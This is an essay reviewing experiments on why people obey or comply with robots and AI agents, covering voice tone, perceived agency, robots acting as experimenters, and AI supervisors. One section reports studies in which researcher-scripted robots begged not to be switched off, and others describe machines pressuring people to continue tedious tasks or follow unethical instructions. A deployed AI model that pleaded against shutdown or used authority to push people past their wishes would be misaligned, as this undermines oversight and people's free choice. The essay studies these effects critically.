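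Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes an experiment by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people made moral judgements with an AI voice agent, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges. They liked the human-like agent better but followed the robotic one more. She attributes this to a tendency to see machines as more objective than people. If she is right, making a machine sound human can reduce its influence.

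An authoritative tone may be more effective than a warm one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, had 36 people listen to synthetic Mandarin voices designed to steer their choices. When the voice sounded authoritative, the share of people choosing the option it promoted rose from 22.7% to 77.3% in a question-answering task, and from 2.9% to 61.7% in a shopping task. These effects are very large for such a small sample, and another team should replicate them before anyone relies on their size. The participants were also choosing between options, which is easier than carrying on with something they want to stop. They may have followed the authoritative voice more because it sounded well informed than out of obedience.

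Smaller changes of tone seem to do less. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites two earlier studies in which a playful robot and a factual one were about equally persuasive. Leschanowsky and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 594 people heard a permission request and pressed a button to accept or decline. The researchers sped up either "accept" or "decline" by 20%, expecting people to favour the slower word. Neither change had a significant effect at any level of intrusiveness. When the researchers combined the two altered versions, people accepted slightly more often than with the normal recording (p = 0.047), but no theory had predicted this, and the researchers advise caution.

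### "You must continue"

Suppose someone renaming files asks to stop, and the computer replies, "You must continue." In plain text, the strength of the order comes almost entirely from the word "must". "Please continue" would be a weaker order, but it wouldn't make the computer seem less socially present. Milgram's prods grew stronger in much the same way, through their wording.

Text can have a tone as well. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), people read an AI's explanations in several tones, one of them authoritative. Of 135 people who noticed the change of tone and commented on it, 55 said it affected their decisions and 59 said it didn't.

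Suppose a flat synthetic voice speaks the same sentence. The computer probably feels a little more like a social being, though the order is no stronger, because the words are the same and are spoken without emphasis. But the order is harder to miss, because a voice interrupts people, while they can put off reading a message on the screen. If more people continued, some might have done so only because the voice got their attention.

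An urgent, human-like voice should add to social presence because it sounds human, and make an order seem stronger because it sounds urgent. An experiment that compared only this voice with the flat one couldn't separate the two effects. It would also need a voice that sounds human but uninterested, like a clerk reading out a queue number, and one that sounds urgent but mechanical, like a cockpit "pull up" warning.

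| How the sentence arrives | Expected social presence | Expected strength of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Low | Set by the wording |
| Flat synthetic voice | Somewhat higher | Same as text, but harder to miss |
| Flat human-like voice | Higher again | Same as the flat synthetic voice |
| Urgent synthetic voice | Close to the flat synthetic voice | Stronger |
| Urgent human-like voice | Highest | Stronger |

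The two columns may overlap in practice, since urgency can make a machine sound as though it cares about the outcome. But Zhang and colleagues found that an exaggerated urgent tone could provoke resistance. The school-shooter study cites an earlier experiment in which people complied more when a robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. Renaming files is not very serious, so a voice that pleaded urgently for more of it would probably sound broken.

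## Does it matter whether the machine seems to act on its own?

Apparent agency is the impression that a machine acts from its own goals and decisions. The most direct evidence on whether people comply because of it comes from experiments by several teams in which a robot asks people not to switch it off. Such a robot seems to want something for itself, whereas a computer that pleads for more renamed files sounds broken, partly because it has nothing to gain from them.

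### Agency without company or command

A puppet can have social presence without apparent agency. Adults at a puppet show may enjoy the puppet's company, and even talk back to it, even though they can see the puppeteer's arm. A robot vacuum that keeps turning away from the stairs seems to be trying to do something, but few people feel they have company while it works.

A machine can have authority without seeming to want anything. Drivers must by law stop at a red light, but nobody thinks the light wants them to stop. When a thermostat's alarm warns that a house is close to freezing, the owner turns up the heating because they rely on the thermostat to be right, without feeling that they have been given an order or that someone is there with them. By contrast, a robot that begs not to be switched off seems to have a strong wish but has no authority to give orders.

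Researchers who study virtual characters use the word agency differently. *Moral conformity in a digital world* explains that, in one of their main theories, agency is the extent to which people think a character represents a real person. Under that definition, a robot that seemed to make all its own decisions would have the least agency.

A machine can seem alive without looking human. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws in front of an industrial robot arm, which leaned and nodded as if it were following their work. The students then switched it off. For some, all the motors cut out at once, and most of these students described the arm as if it had died. For the others, the arm slowly folded before shutting down, and most said it had gone to sleep. But the arm never asked to stay on, so the students didn't have to choose between a machine's apparent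 wishes and a person's instruction.

### A robot's request against a human's instruction

In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), 106 students in Hungary each worked with a Nao robot on a simple task, which for most of them meant guiding it across a grid of tiles. Before they began, the experimenter told them to switch the robot off at the end. When they were about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

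Seventy-one students switched the robot off despite its plea. The researchers counted the other 35, a third of the total, as leaving it on, but these included people who told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching the robot off was safe and wouldn't harm it, and they all then switched it off. The study is therefore better evidence that a plea makes people stop and ask what to do than that it makes them refuse.

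The Hungarian study is still a valuable test, because what the robot said conflicted with what the human in charge had asked for, whereas in the file-renaming study the two agreed. Participants in Hungary who held back from switching the robot off were going against the only one with official authority. Delegated authority doesn't explain their reluctance well, since nobody had put the robot in charge of its own switch. Reliance doesn't either, because the robot gave no expert advice and only said it was afraid.

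The researchers also varied the students' standing relative to the robot. Some students worked as its equals, with student and robot each telling the other which steps were allowed. Others supervised it, giving permission but not needing it. A control group only described a route to the robot. Őrsi and colleagues expected people to give way more often to an equal, but similar proportions held back in each group: 13 of 38 equals, 10 of 35 supervisors and 12 of 33 in the control group.

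People's status did affect how long they took to decide. Supervisors were quicker to reject the robot's request and slower to accept it. The researchers suggest that supervisors found it harder to accept that the robot could control them. This is plausible, but only ten supervisors rejected the request, so their average time could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on attitudes is weaker than the researchers suggest in their summary. They report that people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave the robot on. But when they directly compared people who switched it off with people who left it on, negative attitudes didn't differ significantly (p = 0.39). They found a link only in a statistical model they chose after a larger one had failed to fit the data. In that model, each extra point on the negative-attitude scale raised the odds of switching the robot off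 by 67%.

The same model linked holding back to feeling tense about the plea. But the students rated their tension afterwards, and the questions included how unsure they had been about switching the robot off. Someone who had just asked the experimenter what to do would naturally score high.

### Hesitating is not refusing

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) reports an earlier, harsher experiment in the Netherlands. Participants spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-guessing game, alongside iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot gave either clever or poor suggestions, in either an agreeable or a pushy manner. The researchers told participants that they would have to switch it off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever.

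The experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie from another room, and the robot immediately began to beg. As the participant turned a dial towards "off", the robot's speech slowed and then stopped.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average when the robot had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so nearly all of the delay came before people touched the dial. Only eight people met the clever, agreeable robot, and the researchers urge great care with the results.

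These participants were alone with the robot when they switched it off, and the experimenter didn't press anyone who delayed. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* wrongly says that an observing scientist forced them to do it, which would make their unanimity meaningless.

Bartneck and colleagues took the hesitation as a sign that the robot seemed alive. People may also have hesitated because they were curious about what a clever robot would say next. Every robot in the experiment begged, so the results can't show what effect the begging had.

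Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, included a robot that did not object to being switched off. Eighty-five people in Germany, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions. The robot chatted about itself with some participants, joking that it had once eaten a pizza as big as it was, and stuck to the task with others. A voice then said over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot."

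When the robot objected to being switched off and said it was scared, 13 of 43 participants left it on, compared with one of 42 when it said nothing. Among those who did switch it off, the objection increased the average time they took from 4.7 seconds to 10.0, not counting the time the robot spent speaking.

| Experiment | What the human said | What people did when the robot objected | Average delay |
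|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Switch it off (ordered just before the plea) | All 38 switched it off | 11.8 to 34.5 seconds, depending on how the robot had behaved |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | 13 of 43 left it on | 10.0 seconds, among those who switched it off |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off (ordered before the task) | 35 of 106 held back, then switched it off after reassurance | 19.6 seconds, whichever way they decided |

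The delays aren't directly comparable, because Bartneck's measurement began at the order and included the time the robot spent begging. The two rates of about a third aren't comparable either, because Horstmann's 13 participants did what the robot asked when no human had told them to do otherwise. In the two experiments with a clear order, all 144 people eventually carried it out.

Horstmann and colleagues describe another experiment in which people obeyed the human in charge. Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of Milgram's experiments with a robot as the learner, and an experimenter urged anyone who wanted to stop to continue. Participants felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot, but all of them went to 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's matching version. A robot's distress seems to trouble people and slow them down, but rarely to stop them while a human in charge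 wants them to continue.

Horstmann's experiment also helps to separate apparent agency from social presence. People liked the chatty robot more than the one that stuck to the task, but they weren't significantly more likely to leave it on, which suggests that good company wasn't their reason for doing so. Among people who switched off a robot that objected, those with the task-focused version hesitated longer, for 14.4 seconds compared with 6.2. The researchers suggest that its sudden show of feeling clashed with people's impression of it as a machine. They think the objection made the robot seem autonomous, so people treated it less like a tool.

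But the silent robot, like the one at the closed door, had made no request. A better comparison would use a robot that asked to stay on for a routine reason, such as to finish saving the data, so that it made the same request without seeming to want anything for itself. If a third of people left that robot on too, apparent agency would have little to do with their decision.

### When people think someone is at the controls

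Researchers can also keep a robot's behaviour the same and change what people believe about it. In one experiment in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (Gary, 2014), 80 adults watched a video of a humanoid robot working on a design with a person. Gary told half the adults that the robot generated its own behaviour and the other half that someone was controlling it remotely. Those who thought the robot acted on its own saw more agency in it and gave it more credit for the design.

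In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues had 33 people teach a robot how to arrange boxes in a room. A hidden operator always controlled the robot, but the researchers told about half the participants that it was autonomous. Those who knew about the operator used an average of 205 words to explain the task, compared with 73 for those who thought the robot was autonomous. The group that knew about the operator also agreed more strongly that the robot could be conscious, as if they attributed some of the operator's mind to it.

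These two studies show that a sentence of explanation can change how people see and address the same robot, but not that people would do more of what it asked. The Manitoba group found no such effect on obedience.

There is more evidence about characters on screens and in virtual reality. Researchers call a character an agent if a computer controls it and an avatar if a person does. *Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments that compared the two. Avatars were more persuasive than agents, according to a later summary (Nowak and Fox, *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2018). Characters that people merely believed to be controlled by a person were also more persuasive than those they believed to be controlled by a computer.

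Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues looked only at virtual reality, pooling 20 studies with 911 participants. When people believed a human controlled a character, they felt more social presence, by 0.65 standard deviations, and rated the character somewhat better, by 0.30. Their behaviour towards it didn't differ significantly. However, *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* found the effect on presence in only about half of the studies it covered.

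The two meta-analyses may disagree because they counted different things. Felnhofer and colleagues suggest that who people think is in control affects their deliberate responses but not their automatic ones. Being persuaded often takes thought, whereas stepping back from a character that comes too close may not. If so, the decision to grant a request could depend on who seems to be asking, even if much other behaviour doesn't.

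Fox's result shows that a human's real goals influence people more than a computer's apparent ones, since people were more easily persuaded when they thought a human was in control. It doesn't show that apparent agency makes a machine less influential, because the avatar in the comparison also had agency, supplied by the person controlling it. To find out whether a machine's apparent goals have any influence, researchers would need to compare it with something that has no goals and nobody controlling it, such as a recording.

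### Pity, or a guess about the researchers

People may have left a pleading robot on because they felt it had some claim on them. Or they may have assumed the plea was part of the researchers' plan and concluded that the researchers wanted the robot left on. They would have been right that the plea was planned, because an experimenter was secretly controlling the robot in all three switch-off experiments.

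People's own explanations support the idea that they felt the robot had a claim on them. Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left the robot on for their reasons, and some gave more than one. Eight felt sorry for the robot, and six didn't want to act against its will. None of the reasons the researchers list was that the experiment seemed to require it, although three people said they had thought they were free to choose. Still, people don't always know why they did something, and they may find it more comfortable to say they felt sorry for the robot than to say they did what they thought the researchers wanted.

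Someone could respect the robot's wish because ignoring it seemed wrong, without believing that the robot was afraid or would suffer. In another of Gary's experiments, 48 adults made a similar distinction when they discussed whether it would be unfair to deny a robot credit for its work. They were willing to say that the robot could be in an unfair situation, especially if they thought it acted on its own, but they also said that it couldn't experience unfairness.

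The hesitation in Bartneck's experiment also seems to support this view. The experimenter gave everyone the same order, yet people waited longest before switching off the clever, agreeable robot. But the instructions had also said that the game's purpose was to develop the robot's personality, so someone who had helped produce a good one might reasonably have wondered whether the researchers really meant to erase it.

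Some people may have been worried mainly about the equipment. Two of Horstmann's participants were afraid of doing something wrong. In Hungary, the experimenter told students that the robot must never be left alone, which makes it sound delicate, and one student later admitted being afraid of ruining it.

The Hungarian students who consulted the experimenter are the hardest to interpret. They were probably torn or confused, since they would have had little reason to ask if the plea had convinced them that the researchers wanted the robot on. Once the experimenter answered, they all switched it off, as people would if they had only been unsure what the researchers wanted. If they had felt an obligation to the robot, a few might have insisted on leaving it on.

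However, the experimenter had also told them that switching the robot off wouldn't harm it, which removes the main reason for pity. Repeating the instruction without mentioning harm could separate the two explanations. People who pitied the robot should still hold back, while those who had been guessing what the researchers wanted should switch it off.

Pity better explains the behavior of Horstmann's 13 participants, who were allowed to do as they liked and mostly said they were thinking of the robot. But pity doesn't seem to be a strong motive. Bartneck's participants had read that they would be erasing the robot's personality forever, which is worse than switching it off for a while, and none of them refused.

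## Obedience to a machine that has been put in charge

The robots that pleaded to stay on had no formal authority over whether they were switched off, and people eventually switched them off whenever a human had given a clear order to do so. Several teams have tested the opposite arrangement, in which a machine runs the session and gives the person instructions. If people comply with machines because they see them as authorities, a robot in charge should get them to do many things they would rather not do.

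People often obey a machine that has been put in charge, although usually less than they obey a human in the same position. It is harder to say how much of this obedience comes from the position itself, because most of the experiments compare a robot in charge with a human in charge, and very few compare it with the same robot without that role.

### A small robot and a man in a lab coat

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports a file-renaming experiment at Manitoba with two experimenters, both called Jim. One was a Nao robot and the other was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The files came in successive batches of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and nobody told the participants how many batches there would be.

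According to the researchers' description, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, the robot sat upright on a desk, looked around the room and gestured emphatically when it urged a participant to continue. A hidden operator in the next room controlled it, using some prepared lines and improvising others. To give the operator time to react, the researchers told participants that the robot needed to think, and a light on its chest blinked while it supposedly did so.

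As in Milgram's procedure, anyone who tried to quit heard up to four prods, and the session ended if they still insisted on quitting after the fourth. They were first asked to continue because the researchers needed more data, then told that there wasn't enough data yet, then that it was essential to continue, and finally that the experiment required it.

With the robot in charge, 46% of people lasted the full 80 minutes, compared with 86% with the human. The researchers had expected people to follow the human and more or less ignore the robot. The groups were small, and the percentages fit 6 of 13 people with the robot and 12 of 14 with the human. With those numbers, the difference would only just reach statistical significance, and one person would change either rate by seven or eight points.

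In their World Economic Forum article, Young and Cormier describe participants arguing with the robot, proposing compromises and using logic to try to change its mind before giving in. Many pointed out that they were free to leave, and then stayed. People don't usually bargain with someone whose permission they don't need, so the bargaining suggests that they thought the robot had some power to release them. It could also have been politeness. A dinner guest who wants to leave may offer to stay for one more coffee without thinking they need the host's permission to go.

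People who thought the robot might be broken also carried on, so they probably weren't relying on its judgement about how much data was enough.

The comparison between the two Jims can't show why participants obeyed the human more. He was an adult of normal size who answered promptly, while the robot was small, had a childlike voice and kept pausing as if to think. *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, 2015) tested some of these differences by putting other machines in charge of the same task. One was a disc-shaped Roomba. Another looked like a computer server and could only make sounds and flash its lights. Of 32 participants, 44% obeyed to the end.

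In their longer paper the following year, Geiskkovitch and colleagues set these machines beside the human experimenter.

| Experimenter | Share who lasted 80 minutes |
|---|---|
| Human | 86% |
| Nao | 46% |
| Disc-shaped robot | 38% |
| Server | 50% |

The first two rates are identical to those from 2013, so they probably come from the same sessions and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The other two are consistent with groups of about eight people, where the difference between 38% and 50% is one person. The team found no effect of the robot's body, but groups this small could have hidden a fairly large one. Still, a box with lights on it did about as well as a humanoid that looked around the room and gestured, which is some evidence against the idea that people obeyed the Nao because of its lifelike body.

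The researchers also told some participants that a person was controlling the robot remotely. This made no detectable difference to obedience, but participants protested less when they thought the robot was autonomous. They protested most strongly against the server.

The team's suggestion that perceived authority matters more is a reasonable guess by elimination, but the experiments varied the robot's body and autonomy without varying its role. A correlation between perceived authority and obedience could also arise because obeying the robot leads people to see it as an authority. Someone who has just renamed files for 80 minutes because a robot insisted may prefer to think that the robot was in charge.

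### The gap narrows in Poland

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the file task with a Pepper robot and a human supervisor. 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. This 12-point gap is less than a third of the gap in Manitoba.

The Manitoba gap was so uncertain that there may be no narrowing to explain. If the gap did narrow, it could be because Pepper is bigger than the Nao, or because people had become much more used to talking machines in the twelve years between the experiments. Researchers would also need about 230 people under each supervisor to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap, and robot laboratories seldom recruit so many.

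Working speed differed more. Participants took an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human. According to ScienceBlog, those under the human renamed about 355 files each, and both supervisors urged on participants who showed reluctance, such as those who paused for more than ten seconds.

At 23 seconds each, 355 files would take more than two hours, well beyond the 80 minutes that participants in Manitoba worked. Unless the Polish sessions were much longer, the 23 seconds must be an average of each person's own average, which a few very slow people can raise a lot. The same could be true of the 82 seconds. The figures therefore don't show whether everyone worked at about a quarter of the speed under Pepper or most people worked at a normal pace while a few nearly stopped.

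In either case, an average of 82 seconds means some people must have repeatedly paused for longer than ten seconds. They presumably heard a lot of encouragement from Pepper, and it didn't make them any quicker.

### Orders to do something wrong

Renaming files harms nobody, so a person who gives in to the robot loses only some time. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, used Milgram's electric shocks instead. Their version had ten buttons and stopped at 150 volts, the most that researchers may now use in such studies, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them*. A professor instructed 20 people and a robot instructed another 20. In both groups, 90% went to the end.

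The 90% rate is weaker evidence than it looks that a robot can have as much authority as a human, because Polish researchers get roughly that rate whenever they run this shortened procedure. Grzyb and Dolinski found the same rate with a human experimenter, and an earlier Polish replication, which the British Psychological Society covered, had the same result. If almost everyone presses all ten buttons, the procedure can't show whether the professor had more authority than the robot.

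The groups were too small to rule out a difference anyway. Since 18 of 20 people obeyed the professor, a standard test would have found a significant difference only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot. A robot with clearly less authority than a professor could easily have produced no significant difference.

By contrast, a much larger set of experiments found that people followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total. The fourth gave participants a financial incentive, so the finding doesn't rest only on what people imagined they would do.

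The two results may both be right. A modest preference for human authority can be detected in a sample of 1,701 people but not in one of 40. The situations also differ. Grzyb's participants had a robot in front of them and started with a very mild shock, so there was no obvious moment at which to object. People have a better chance to refuse an unethical instruction when it arrives all at once.

Lanz and colleagues found that people attributed less of a mind to an AI supervisor than to a human one, which partly explained why they followed it less. The researchers tested this explanation by varying how much mind the supervisor seemed to have, using an AI supervisor in one experiment and a human supervisor in another. Personal characteristics also mattered, including age and a general tendency to comply without dissent.

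*Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) suggests that people may resist a machine's unethical instructions because they are less willing to follow machines in general, not because they hold on to their morals better when a machine tempts them. In six experiments with 1,642 people in China, participants also followed an AI supervisor less than a human one when it recommended doing good.

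In the first of these experiments, participants imagined being a junior employee at a company that organised environmental volunteering at weekends. They said how many hours a year they would volunteer. An email from their supervisor, either "Manager Wang" or "Algorithm CSD300", recommended 416 hours, and participants could then change their answer. The manager and the algorithm had the same formal authority. Each was described as carrying out daily performance evaluations and appeared above the employee on an organisational chart.

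Xu and colleagues measured compliance by dividing how far people moved toward the recommendation by how far from it they had started, so 0 means no change and 1 means full agreement. Average compliance was 0.67 for the manager and 0.34 for the algorithm (p = 0.047). When the researchers controlled for participants' age, gender and familiarity with AI, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.067).

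The scoring exaggerates changes by people whose first offer was close to the recommendation. Someone who first offered 400 hours and then cut this to 300, for example, would score -6.25. Scores were nearly three times as spread out in the algorithm group as in the manager group, which suggests a few extreme values like this one. These could produce most of the difference between the groups.

In a second, more convincing experiment, students said how far they would walk in a week to raise money for disabled people, and then a supervisor recommended 98,000 steps. The scores were 0.64 for a human supervisor and 0.45 for an AI (p = 0.018), with a similar spread in each group. Here the supervisor stressed that students were free to choose, so resentment at being ordered around by software is unlikely to explain the difference.

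### The same robot as a helper and as the boss

All these studies put a machine and a human in the same role. To measure the effect of the role itself, researchers need to compare the same machine with and without it. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, came closest to this.

In University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, Saunderson describes an experiment that varied two kinds of authority, using a Pepper robot and 32 volunteers. Formal authority comes from a role, such as teacher or boss, and real authority comes from controlling something people want, such as money. For some volunteers, Pepper was the experimenter, while for others Saunderson was the experimenter and Pepper helped. Everyone did three tasks twice, once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with it taking money away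 for wrong ones.

The tasks tested attention and memory. In one task described in Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, participants listened to a string of directions, such as up, left and right, then said where on a grid they would end up. After they gave a first answer, Pepper suggested a different one, and they gave a final answer. The researchers measured how much the suggestion influenced that final answer.

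The researchers expected Pepper to be more persuasive as the experimenter than as a helper, but it was less persuasive. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports a success rate of about 60% with both men and women when Pepper was a helper, and about 45% with women and 25% with men when it was the experimenter. The robot was also more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties.

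The difference between men and women attracted a lot of attention, and Saunderson suggested that men might have felt threatened by a robot in charge. But only about 16 people met Pepper as the experimenter, perhaps eight of them men, which is too few to conclude much about men.

The main result has a problem too. Pepper was alone with the participant when it was the experimenter, but when it was the helper, a human experimenter was also in the room. In the recording that Hopkin plays, the experimenter turns to the robot after the participant's first guess and asks what it thinks. This small endorsement shows the participant that he considers the robot's opinion worth hearing. Participants might also have been reluctant to ignore a helper in front of the man who had introduced it. Pepper may therefore have been more persuasive as a helper because it had a human's support, not because it lacked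 authority.

Participants could also have suspected a trick when the robot running the memory test hinted at the answer, especially since the robot was about to dock their winnings.

Changing an answer at Pepper's suggestion is reliance rather than obedience, and the robot's rank has little to do with it. Pepper suggested where a path ended on a grid or how many police stations there were, and a sensible person follows such a suggestion if they think the robot counted better than they did.

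The Hungarian experiment with the robot that was afraid of the dark also varied rank, which made little difference to how many students held back. So the two experiments that changed a robot's rank but not the robot itself give no sign that higher rank brings more compliance. Neither tested an order to carry on with something unpleasant, which is what the Manitoba study is famous for.

That test would be easy to set up. A Nao could sit at the other desk as a fellow volunteer, rename files of its own, and say the same four lines whenever the participant tried to leave. If 46% of participants still stayed for 80 minutes, the robot's role as experimenter would have added nothing to their obedience.

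### Guards that nobody introduced

In a laboratory, a researcher usually introduces the robot before it gives any orders, but a robot on guard duty may have to give orders without an introduction. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams placed a large two-armed robot called PR2 at the exit of a building, where it told people to leave another way. According to Chang and colleagues, the robot followed people closely, spoke in a low, dominating voice and opened its arms to block their path.

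About 60% of people did what the robot told them, although no one had explained what right it had to give them instructions. Those who complied thought the robot was less aggressive than the others did. Perhaps they obeyed because they weren't intimidated and trusted that it had a good reason. Or perhaps, having given way to it, they preferred to remember it as polite.

The request was also easy to follow, since using another exit takes only an extra minute or so and a robot with its arms spread makes the first exit less convenient. Some of the 60% may have been walking around an obstacle, as they would with a wet floor sign.

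Other guard robots have had mixed success. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which a robot patrolled an area where people could take food. About 90% of people noticed the robot, and it discouraged them from taking food, but less effectively than a human sitting quietly. About 10% of people took food even though they knew the robot was watching. People ignored another robot that asked them to keep a safe distance from one another. Children have even abused robots that asked them to move out of the way.

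A robot can also have authority because it resembles a respected person. In another experiment that Chang and colleagues describe, an android built to look like a famous professor got people to take a USB key from a hidden box and shred documents. This worked only with people who already knew of the professor's achievements and found the robot credible.

### Is legitimacy what robots lack?

When Pepper was less persuasive as the experimenter, Saunderson looked for an explanation in research on human leaders and settled on legitimacy, which is people's acceptance that someone's authority is rightful. If the owner of a firm makes his 19-year-old nephew the head of accounts, everyone in the department knows the nephew is in charge, but they may not think he should be, and they may do as little for him as they can get away with.

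Saunderson told Popular Science that a leader's legitimacy usually depends on people feeling that they share an identity and some goals with the leader, and trusting the leader to achieve those goals. Robots do badly on both counts. Pepper is, in his words, "a bag of wires and bolts", and most of the participants had never met a social robot, so they had no experience on which to base trust.

If he is right, people should generally obey machines less than they obey humans in the same role. The experiments mostly agree with this.

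| Study | What people had to do | Human in charge | Machine in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Rename files for 80 minutes | 86% | 46% |
| Maj and colleagues | Rename files | 75% | 63% |
| Haring and colleagues, civilians | Keep practising after asking to stop | 1,292 seconds | 574 to 588 seconds |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Give shocks up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% |
| Lanz and colleagues | Follow unethical instructions | Higher | Lower |
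| Xu and colleagues, first two experiments | Follow a recommendation to do good (0 to 1) | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.34 to 0.45 |

Only the shock experiment shows no gap, and it could not have shown one. The gap in Haring's study also held for military cadets.

A difference between how much people obey humans and how much they obey machines is a weak test of why they obey, because nearly every explanation predicts one. A human experimenter is a more vivid social presence than a robot and probably seems more competent. He can also be offended, and someone who walks out on the actor in the lab coat has to do it to his face and may worry about what he thinks of them.

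Xu and colleagues found some support for this last explanation. They measured how much people worried about being judged, with questions such as whether the supervisor would look down on them if they performed poorly. People worried less about an algorithm's judgement than about a manager's, which helped explain why they followed its instructions less. People followed the AI more when the researchers made it seem more human.

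This evidence again gives social presence at least a partial role, since people can only fear the opinion of something that seems able to have one. Lanz's finding about perceived mind fits this. So the two largest sets of experiments on AI supervisors, in which the machine's official position was clear, both trace the gap to how far people saw the supervisor as having a mind.

A defender of the legitimacy explanation could reply that these are the reasons people don't accept a machine as a rightful boss. Perhaps nobody thinks a thing without a mind is entitled to manage them. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to test. If any reason for ignoring a machine counts as a lack of legitimacy, then saying the machine lacks legitimacy only restates that people ignored it. Researchers would need to measure legitimacy separately, preferably by asking people, before the robot gives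 its first order, whether it is entitled to run the session.

Chang and colleagues have come closest to such a measurement. In their video study, people in Taiwan imagined being a visitor whom Pepper was guiding around a history museum. In one version, Pepper gave short, prompt answers and moved in straight lines. In the other, it chatted freely, took between half a second and five seconds to reply, moved in fits and starts, and, with its back turned, commented on what the visitor was doing. The researchers hoped these habits would give Pepper more authority by making it seem highly capable or by making people suspect that a human was involved.

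Pepper then asked people to fill in a questionnaire, walk with it to its charger, donate 1,000 yen to robot research and listen to an advertisement. People agreed to an average of 3.53 of the four requests when Pepper was chatty and 3.42 when it wasn't (p = 0.047). They rated the chatty robot as having slightly less authority (3.87 against 4.09).

The researchers then calculated how much of the effect on compliance came from perceived authority. Each extra point of perceived authority went with 0.10 more requests granted. Participants saw the chatty robot as having slightly less authority, which reduced the requests granted by about 0.02, but other factors increased them by 0.13. Several participants found the chatty robot interesting or felt that it understood the visitor, while those who saw the other version complained that the robot was cold and rigid. Pleasant conversation seems to have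 increased compliance more than the loss of authority reduced it.

All of these effects are tiny, and the requests barely tested obedience. About 98% of people agreed to donate the 1,000 yen, which was easy because they didn't have to pay it. The question about authority was also vague, asking how strongly people felt "the presence of an authority in the room". Some may have been thinking of the museum, and a few said the robot had authority because it represented the museum. People also answered this question after deciding on the requests, so those who had agreed to everything might have granted the robot some authority to explain why they had agreed.

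Even so, the participants' comments are evidence against legitimacy as the main explanation. Most said the decision was theirs whether or not the robot had authority. They mentioned whether a request was reasonable and easy far more often than whether the robot had a right to make it. People may not consider rightful authority at all when asked for small favours.

It is unclear how much legitimacy matters even with human authorities. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) question whether people need a prestigious institution or a scientific purpose behind an order before they obey it. Milgram's results from the dingy office in Bridgeport raised the same doubt. If people will give shocks for an experimenter with little institutional backing, a robot's lack of it may not reduce obedience much in that procedure, which could also explain why people obeyed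 the robot and the professor equally.

Legitimacy probably explains part of the gap between machines and humans, particularly when people feel that a boss is pushing them around. The explanation has the least support where it is most needed, in the comparison between Pepper as helper and Pepper as experimenter. It was proposed to explain that result, so the result isn't independent evidence for it, and a human's endorsement explains the result about as well.

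### Starting, continuing and working hard

"Obedience" may also be too broad a word for what these experiments measured. A person can obey a supervisor by starting a task, by staying when they would rather leave, or by putting some effort into the work. The supervisor's role seems to affect each of these differently.

People readily start a task when a machine tells them to. Saunderson told Popular Science that participants knocked on the door, heard Pepper ask them to come in and looked around for the human. Most were visibly uncomfortable for 30 seconds to two minutes, but they shut the door and sat down as Pepper asked, and all of them finished the study. In Haring's experiment, too, which coach people had made no significant difference until they first tried to move on. Participants in both studies had agreed to take part, and the first instruction only told them how to do what they had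 come for.

Being put in charge probably increases obedience to a robot most when someone has to say what happens next. If the researchers have left that to a robot, people go along, though they might have followed a sign on the desk just as readily.

Continuing is different, because by then the person wants something else. The instructions no longer help them do what they came for, so whether they continue depends more on the supervisor's standing. The human supervisor's advantage over the robot appears at this stage, and it was large in Manitoba and in Haring's experiments and smaller in Poland. The robots still kept many people going, but we can't say how many stayed because of the robot's role, since no one has run the file task with a robot that held no position or with no supervisor at all.

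Effort may depend on the supervisor even more than obedience does. Under Pepper, 63% of people obeyed, close to the 75% who obeyed the human, but the average time per file was more than three times as long. A person who is too polite or too unsure to walk out can still slow down without refusing. Maj told ScienceBlog that automation doesn't necessarily make work more efficient if nobody has thought about the psychology.

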